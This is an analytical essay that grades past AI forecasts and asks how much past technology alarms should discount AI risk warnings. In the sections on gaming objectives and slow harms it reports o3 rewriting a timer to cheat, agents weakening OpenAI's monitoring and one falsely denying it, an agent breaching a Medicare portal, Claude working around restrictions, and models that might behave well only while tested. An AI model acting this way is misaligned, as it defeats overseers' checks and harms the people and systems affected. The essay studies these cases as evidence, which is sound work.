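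They did not predict that AI would stop improving, so Todd's results don't count against them. In a companion piece for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to matter a great deal. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

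In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's starting point was that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, put the figures for late 2024 at 45 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 and 1 to 7 percent of work hours. They estimated that it saved 1.4 percent of all work time. By August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same series of surveys, 60.8 percent of adults used generative AI. It took up 5.3 percent of work hours and saved 2.1 percent of work time.

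Those numbers partly support both sides. Generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, so adoption hardly seems slow. But the time saved, 2.1 percent, is only about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, up from 34 minutes some 20 months earlier. If it kept growing by the same amount each year, it would reach 10 percent in about 2045. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so that date only illustrates how far the present pace is from transformative.

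Use at work may even have dipped. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of workers in the same series used generative AI at work in May, up from 40.7 percent in November 2025. The share fell to 40.5 percent in August. With about 4,500 people in each survey, sampling error would not usually produce a drop that large, though summer holidays might explain some of it.

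Surveys differ on how many people use AI because they define use differently. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 percent of American employees use it at least weekly. Surveys agree more on how unevenly people use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin et al., 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu et al., 2026) found that the 9 percent of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

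The hours workers report could miss some of the change. A programmer who leaves several AI agents running overnight may report ten minutes of use. The companies' revenue has grown much faster than the hours in these surveys, which would make sense if agents were doing more work unattended.

The claim that transformation will take decades is unresolved, because less than two years have passed. It implies no large economic effect in the short term, and that has held up so far. Todd, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much else, also finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

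Their thesis will be hard to grade even in hindsight. They describe it as a way of understanding cause and effect rather than a set of specific predictions, and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. In 2025 they wrote that their reasoning applied even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. If society changes quickly after such an event, a defender could say that the framework never covered that case. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organizations to limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do.

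Narayanan and Kapoor made one capability claim that people are now testing. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close, though he has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

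Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one of the main comparisons uses human forecasts from 2024, while the AI systems have improved since then. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, but the objection is fair. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a live contest, which avoids this problem. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the spring of 2025 they had won by 20. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if a ceiling exists, but AI would also reach parity on its way to a clear lead, so their claim is unresolved.

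### Fraud, hacking and fake media

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned about what criminals and governments would do with AI. They considered only techniques that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Unlike most of television's critics, they wrote before many people used the technology they worried about.

They expected AI to automate the research behind targeted fraud, so that criminals would no longer have to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and researching a single victim by hand. They also expected fraudsters to imitate people's voices. Both happened, so the verdict is "occurred". In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. About 54 percent clicked the link in messages that AI had researched and written, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with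 12 percent for ordinary spam. Early that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes.

The warning about hacking took more than seven years to come true, longer than the fraud warning. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to take over the skilled labor in cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented findings. The claim still counts as "occurred" because attackers used AI this way and got into real systems.

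The third warning was that realistic fake video and audio would deceive the public and make truthful political debate harder. Convincing fakes are now easy to make, and some have deceived people, but nobody has measured a general collapse in people's ability to tell what is true, so this harm "occurred in weaker form". The focus on politics also drew attention away from the most common abuse. When the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019, 96 percent were pornographic, nearly all made from images of women who had not consented.

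A more specific version of the political warning concerned 2024, when dozens of countries voted. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press in late 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but added that he hoped to be wrong. Most experts said only that fakes could swing an election, which is almost impossible to refute. Many commentators made or implied the stronger claim that fakes would swing one, which can be graded.

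As far as anyone can show, the predicted harm from AI fakes in the 2024 elections did not occur. The best-known American fake was a robocall in President Biden's voice that told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It reached at most about 25,000 people, and Biden won. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers found on its platforms during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Romania's constitutional court did annul a presidential vote over online manipulation, but the evidence concerned coordinated accounts and hidden payments on TikTok more than AI fakes.

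### Systems that game their objectives

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were concerned with accidents rather than crime. One of their five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Their example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. They thought reward hacking would become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex.

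An early case appeared within months, when a program OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race. Advanced models also exploit the way they are scored in serious work. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it rewrote the timer used to measure the program's speed.

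Recent incidents outside the test environment are related but not identical. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. One of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

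When an agent gets past a barrier to finish its task, the behavior is closer to side effects, another of the 2016 problems, than to cheating on its score. Side effects occur when a system pursuing its goal damages something that nobody told it to protect. Both problems have therefore turned up in practice. The damage has been small so far. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, though he also called the breach "completely unacceptable". This roughly matches what Amodei and colleagues wrote when they called small accidents a "very concrete threat" and said that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. The claims about gaming objectives and small accidents both get "occurred".

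Companies published most of these cases themselves, so the true number is unknown. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and some of the best evidence for their forecast comes from that company. But few companies would invent incidents that bring complaints from police and governments.

### Radiologists and other jobs

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The remark combines a capability claim with an implied adoption claim, that hospitals would soon stop needing new radiologists.

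By 2021 some programs could match specialists at single tasks, such as reading mammograms, but none could do the whole job, so the five-year claim did not come true. The ten-year period ended in November 2026. It is unresolved whether the newest systems interpret scans better than specialists.

Hinton's adoption claim clearly failed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that radiologists' average pay had risen 48 percent since 2015. Hospitals that had followed his advice would have made a shortage worse. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analyzing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2016 he spoke as an enthusiast and made the usual enthusiast's mistake of inferring what employers will do with a machine from what it can do.

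Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper and now Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader forecast in May 2025, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the period runs until 2030, so the claim is unresolved.

There are some early signs of job losses. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, however, the industry's own association says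 its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

### Takeover and extinction

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date or probability for extinction. Forecasts that AI will take control from people or wipe them out are unresolved and should not be marked as failed just because people are still in charge.

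These are conditional harm claims, most of which depend on systems more capable than any that exist. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the question of whether advanced AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will do harm. In an October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence about what more capable models would do.

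A good record on short-term questions doesn't show who is right about extinction risk either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of that risk. Unlike the other claims here, a prediction of extinction can only be scored as unresolved or wrong, because nobody would be left to record that it was correct.

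### Does the older pattern recur?

Forecasts about AI only partly repeat the pattern from television and the internet. All three resolved adoption claims were wrong. Two were too low, as with the earlier technologies, and Hinton's was too high. Most of the harm claims that can be graded described something real, which does match the earlier pattern. Of the six claims about fraud, hacking, fake media, elections, gamed objectives and small accidents, four came true in full and a fifth in weaker form.

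Forecasts of harm therefore score better than forecasts of adoption even on the strict count, which was not true for older technologies. This probably reflects how the claims were written more than anything about AI. Brundage, Amodei and their colleagues described how harm could occur but not how much, so they could hardly exaggerate. The election forecasts predicted a large outcome in a specific year, and were wrong. So few claims, all from well-known texts, can't establish a hit rate for AI warnings.

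One forecaster's record fits what Wise found about older predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point Kokotajlo has conceded. Almost nobody foresaw the specific harms that chatbots did to some users' mental health, such as encouraging delusions, though people had worried about addiction in general terms.

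| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | Capability | Did not occur, far too low |
| AI is very unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Capability | Did not occur |
| AI will not turn arbitrary proofs into checkable form in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Capability | Did not occur |
| AI will not manage four other tasks, such as cooking in any kitchen, in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Capability | Unresolved |
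| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Capability | Unresolved |
| Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years | Hinton, 2016 | Capability | Did not occur |
| Hospitals will stop needing new radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| AI will assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | Adoption | Did not occur, too low |
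| OpenAI and Anthropic will have revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Adoption | Did not occur, too low |
| AI's transformative effects will take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Adoption | Unresolved |
| AI will make targeted fraud cheap | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Harm | Occurred |
| AI will automate skilled hacking | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Harm | Occurred, but late |
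| Fake media will deceive the public and damage political debate | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| AI fakes will swing the 2024 elections | Various | Harm | Did not occur |
| AI systems will increasingly game their objectives | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Harm | Occurred |
| AI systems will cause small accidents | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Harm | Occurred |
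| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030 | Dario Amodei, 2025 | Harm | Unresolved |
| AI will take control from people or cause their extinction | Various | Conditional harm | Unresolved |

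## How much should past critics' record affect belief in AI risk warnings?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often argue from history. They say that earlier generations worried about coffee, television and mechanical looms, but life improved, so today's worries will probably come to nothing too. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, is a recent example, and its full title adds that "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse".

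Past critics' record justifies some scepticism about AI warnings, mainly about the size of the predicted damage. It is a poor guide to whether AI could cause a catastrophe of a kind that few earlier technologies could.

### The argument from past panics

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* makes the boldest case for discounting AI warnings because of past critics' record. Its author, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics, none of which, in his view, came true. He lists forecasts of famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and adds that people have feared automation since the Luddites, although it created more jobs than it destroyed. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. So even by his account,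 one extreme fear about a technology was well founded.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, prefers cultural examples. Besides the coffee comparison that algon33 attributes to him, he has compared AI safety campaigners to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which resisted the printing press. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he credited the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. But churchmen who feared printing would weaken their authority were right, because printed pamphlets helped spread the Reformation.

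The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized the word "technopanic" in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He used it for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley apply the word to AI but accept that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats". They object to scare tactics and to the rules that frightened politicians might write. This more limited claim could be right even if some of the fears are justified.

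A better argument than any of these is that most new technologies have done more good than harm, and nearly all of them, good or bad, attracted alarming forecasts. If both claims are true, such forecasts don't help identify the dangerous technologies, and someone who knew nothing else about AI should expect it to do more good than harm. Even algon33, who thinks past critics were often right, concedes that people "could do worse" than to assume new technology is always good.

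### Alexander's reply

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten to the comparison between AI warnings and a failed warning about coffee. He parodied the argument as reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI is a fish. He wrote that one failed warning shows only that warnings sometimes fail, which everyone already knew.

Alexander then tries to repair the argument by suggesting that the coffee story may be meant to remind people of many panics that came to nothing. But they could just as easily think of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. Dismissing a warning because it resembles past panics requires first showing that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks this lies somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

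More examples add little evidence if the speaker searched for ones that support their claim. Suppose someone who wants to show that Russia will win a war reports that Russia has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in war, a listener learns only that Russia leads in at least one, which was almost certain anyway. A fact chosen at random would be slightly stronger evidence.

Alexander also applies this standard to his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had found this story persuasive, but it has the same fault as the coffee story. It refutes only the few people who are completely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible.

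Alexander is right about single examples but too pessimistic about counting. Mazur's study of 31 health alarms is part of the count he asks for, and it found more true warnings than false ones. A count of dangers that raised no alarm is still missing.

*AI #45*, a newsletter post, collects other replies to writer Daniel Jeffries's widely read thread about coffee. Journalist Matthew Yglesias pointed out that the same thread could have been used against people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone. Another reader noted that radium was also once sold as a refreshing drink.

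### What a wrong forecast of adoption shows

Jeffries concluded that AI would "find a way forward" and that children who grow up with it would wonder what the fuss was about. These forecasts concern use and public opinion, not harm. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues, with examples from Venetian scribes to the Luddites, that opponents have very rarely blocked a new technology for good. This history is decent evidence that AI will keep spreading, but no evidence that it will be safe. Leaded gasoline was harmful, yet it spread almost everywhere and most drivers gave it no thought.

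A critic's failed forecast that a technology would not spread is no evidence against a forecast of harm, unless both depend on the same false belief. Stoll's mistake about online shopping doesn't make online harassment any less real. But if a critic says that a machine is too crude to sell and that its crudeness will cause accidents, a better machine undermines both claims.

Wide adoption can even make a predicted harm more likely. The chance of a harm that requires wide use is

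P(harm) = P(wide use) × P(harm if use is wide)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device has a 20 percent chance of catching on and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of closing the libraries. The overall chance that it closes them is 6 percent. Once the device has caught on, that chance rises to 30 percent because adoption is no longer in doubt, even though the critic understands libraries no better than before.

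Many warnings about AI no longer depend on a forecast of wide adoption, since most American adults now use generative AI. Forecasts that AI will take control from people also require it to become far more capable. Doubters have predicted progress in capability badly, as the superforecasters did with the Mathematical Olympiad. Their error weakens one reason for dismissing takeover forecasts, but it isn't evidence about whether very capable systems would try to take control. People who forecast a takeover still have to show that they would.

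### How far should a warning move a belief?

A warning is evidence of danger if people warn about harmful technologies more often than about harmless ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

LR = P(warning | harmful) / P(warning | harmless)

To update a belief, multiply the odds of harm before the warning by this ratio.

Suppose 10 percent of new technologies are seriously harmful, and critics warn in advance about 80 percent of the harmful ones and 50 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so a warning raises the odds of serious harm from 1:9 to 1.6:9, and the probability from 10 percent to about 15 percent.

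| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone warns | 80 | 450 | 530 |
| Nobody warns | 20 | 450 | 470 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 530 technologies that someone warned about, 80 (15 percent) were harmful. The other 85 percent of the warnings were false alarms. Yet technologies with a warning were still 50 percent more likely to be harmful than technologies overall (15 percent versus 10 percent), and only about 4 percent of those without a warning were harmful (20 of 470). Most of Finley's tornado warnings were also wrong, but his forecasts were much better than chance.

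Suppose critics warn about every technology, as LeCun's examples might suggest. Both rates are then 100 percent, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 10 percent. So a history of false alarms can make a new warning worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to think AI is safer than it seemed before the warning.

A warning is reassuring only if harmless technologies attract more warnings than harmful ones. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten half-seriously suggested that a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem less likely, because predicted disasters usually don't happen and big events usually surprise everyone. The idea isn't absurd, since people have warned much more about children's entertainment than about asbestos. But nobody has measured whether harmless technologies in general attract more warnings than harmful ones.

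### Which of these numbers can history supply?

The historical record does not provide any of the three numbers in the example. Researchers would need a list of harmful technologies that included the ones nobody warned about to estimate the 80 percent, and a list of harmless technologies, many of which drew no comment, to estimate the 50 percent. The 10 percent depends on what counts as a technology and how much harm counts as serious.

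Mazur's study instead gives the share of warnings that were valid, 58 percent, which corresponds to the 15 percent in the example. Converting it to a likelihood ratio requires knowing how common hazards were to begin with. If 10 percent of the products and practices that could have caused an alarm were hazardous, a warning raised the odds of a hazard from 1:9 to 58:42, a likelihood ratio of about 12. If 40 percent were hazardous, the ratio was about 2. If 58 percent were, the warnings carried no information.

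Half of the 20 resolved harm claims about technologies before AI were exaggerated: the harm occurred, but it was less severe than critics predicted. The sample is small and far from random, but it is a reason to expect AI to do less damage, for example to jobs, than its critics predict.

The same discount is less reassuring for the most extreme forecasts. Dividing the death toll in an extinction forecast by 100 still leaves about 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. The discount also may not apply, because an attempt by AI to take control might either fail and kill nobody or succeed completely, with little chance of anything in between.

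### Slow harms and sudden ones

Most of the harms that past critics got right developed slowly. Lead built up in children's blood over decades, and television took years to affect voting. People had time to notice the damage and respond, though they often wasted that time. Even slow change can be too fast for the people it hurts. Transformer points to "Engels' Pause", the roughly three decades before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not.

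Some sceptics also expect AI's dangers to build up gradually. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that before anyone builds a superintelligent, hostile machine there will be "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines", and before those, merely annoying ones. Schneier therefore thinks people will see new risks coming long before they arrive. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI but wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements.

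LeCun made a similar argument to The Hub (2023), saying that superhuman AI would not arrive in a single event. He said engineers would first build weaker systems, keep them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and make them smarter step by step. If they could not make such systems safe, they would not build them.

Events so far support part of this argument. AI agents that cheat on tests and get around restrictions fit Brooks's description of annoying machines, and they appeared while the damage was still small. But some incidents happened on live government websites, so companies had not kept those agents in a sandbox. Early signs may also mislead people if a more capable system can tell when someone is testing it and behave well until the test ends.

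LeCun's optimism also depended on a forecast. In the same interview he called language models like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", and his reassurance was about a safer design that nobody had yet built. He did not believe that making language models bigger would produce human-level intelligence, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. The bet runs until 2028, but the leading AI systems are still language models.

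In *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes the claim that there is no risk from the claim that there is no risk because people will solve the problem. LeCun makes the second claim. He compares AI to jet engines, which are safe because engineers put enormous effort into making them so, and to nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people gave up as too dangerous. In these examples people acted on reasonable fears, so the examples are poor support for the claim that fears of technology are groundless.

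### Why nobody can record an extinction

Nobody would survive to record a correct warning of human extinction, so any history of such warnings can contain only failed ones. If 1,000 worlds each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, about 349 worlds would survive (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰). Historians in each surviving world would find ten warnings of extinction that had not come true. If the technologies had been harmless, all 1,000 worlds would have survived, and their historians would have found the same record.

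Some philosophers say those historians should treat their survival as evidence of safety, because safe worlds survive more often. In this example, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety would be about 2.9 (1/0.349). Others reply that the historians could only have observed survival, so it isn't evidence either way.

The relevant record is much shorter than ten cases. If Lewis is right that nuclear weapons are the only earlier technology that could have caused such a catastrophe, it contains only one case, which included several close calls. One case can't show how often dangerous technologies end in disaster.

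### Warnings from the people who build AI

Manufacturers have usually played down the dangers of their own products, as the lead industry did, but some of the strongest warnings about AI come from the people building it. In *Import AI 431* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but Clark writes that with AI they are real creatures.

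Others think such warnings deserve no extra weight. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Fortune (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking about forecasts of mass unemployment, said "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. LeCun has an interest too, since he now runs a company developing an alternative to language models.

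This dispute can be framed as one over the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely builders are to warn about a dangerous product than a safe one. Suppose they would warn about a dangerous product 60 percent of the time but, because warnings invite regulation, about a safe one only 20 percent of the time. The ratio is then 3, and a warning raises a 10 percent belief that the product is dangerous to 25 percent. If warnings are good advertising, builders might warn about a safe product 50 percent of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the belief rises only to about 12 percent. These numbers are invented, and probably neither set fits every speaker.

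A warning should count for more when the speaker gives something up to make it, and for less when it comes from an executive who is raising money for the product. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. According to LeCun's interview with The Hub, Hinton had come to think that human-level AI might be about 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. Amodei and Olah described reward hacking in 2016, years before they had a company of their own to promote.

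Another reader on Astral Codex Ten suggests the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bombs, as the closest precedent. In June 1945 some of them warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb on Japan without notice would start a nuclear arms race. An arms race did follow, though it might have happened anyway. These builders were right about a major danger, but a single precedent is no better evidence than the single example of coffee.

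### Mazur's early signs

Mazur's two signs of a true alarm are that it comes from ordinary research and that there is a lack of similar alarms in the news. AI warnings are mixed on both. Some come from scientists at recognized institutions, but others come from campaigners and company executives. The 2016 paper on accidents came out before most people had heard of such problems, but today's warnings appear amid constant news about AI.

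These signs deserve little weight here, because nobody seems to have tested them beyond the health alarms Mazur studied, none of which involved a machine that might act on its own. His finding that hype is a poor guide to whether a warning is true may be more useful, since it means lurid headlines about AI are not a reason to dismiss the research behind them.

### The record of extreme forecasts

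*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) gives the best evidence against the most extreme warnings. The political scientist John Mueller responds to claims that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade by listing earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything was near, the diplomat Joseph Grew was certain of war with the Soviet Union, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought a worse war was already clearly coming. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving inevitably toward nuclear war.

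These eminent people were far too confident. But their failure refutes forecasts of near certainty, not a forecast of 10 percent. If five independent disasters each had a 10 percent chance of happening, there would be a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them happened. It would take 29 such disasters to bring that chance below 5 percent. Mueller's five forecasts are also not independent, since they all concern a great war, and he chose them because they failed. The prime minister was also partly right, since the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans, though it did not end European civilization.

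Lewis's list has a similar problem. He cites a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, then notes that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis suggests.

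Forecasts that a technology will end the world have sometimes come from people outside the field. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, partly because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the question and found no danger. AI researchers disagree with one another about whether AI could cause human extinction, so the collider is a poor comparison for AI risk warnings.

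### The cost of acting on a false alarm

A person can believe a warning and still oppose a particular response to it. Byrnes considers extinction from AI a very big problem but was weakly against a proposed ban on training large models. Thierer's argument is mostly about how to respond. According to the abstract of the 2013 article, reproduced by Technology Liberation Front (2013), even valid concerns call for learning, experimentation and resilience before regulation, because precautionary rules slow progress and prevent useful learning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues that the urge to legislate usually "outruns its justification". Lewis adds that bad rules would hurt poorer people more than elites.

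Excessive caution can kill people. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity. If fear delayed an AI system that could find new medicines, the people it would have saved would be as hard to identify as those who died from the pollution.

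Safety rules don't always stop progress. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has imagined how much poorer the world would be if "Typewriter Doomers" had persuaded governments to allow only safe typewriters. *AI #45* offers bridges as a counterexample. In the 1850s, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel strongly opposed mandatory safety standards for bridges. Governments eventually adopted standards, and engineers continued to design radically new bridges.

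Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the probability of harm. A simple rule is to act if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the harm occurs and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $200 billion loss. It is worthwhile if p is above 10 percent. In the earlier example, a warning raised the probability from 10 to 15 percent, which would be enough to justify the rule even though most such warnings are false.

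The loss from extinction, L, is so large that almost any probability, p, seems to justify almost any precaution. Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where this reasoning should stop. Thierer prefers learning from mistakes, but that works only if people survive them.

Some precautions are also dangerous. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so such a policy would need much stronger evidence than a warning alone. Testing models before release has far smaller downsides and would be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were small.
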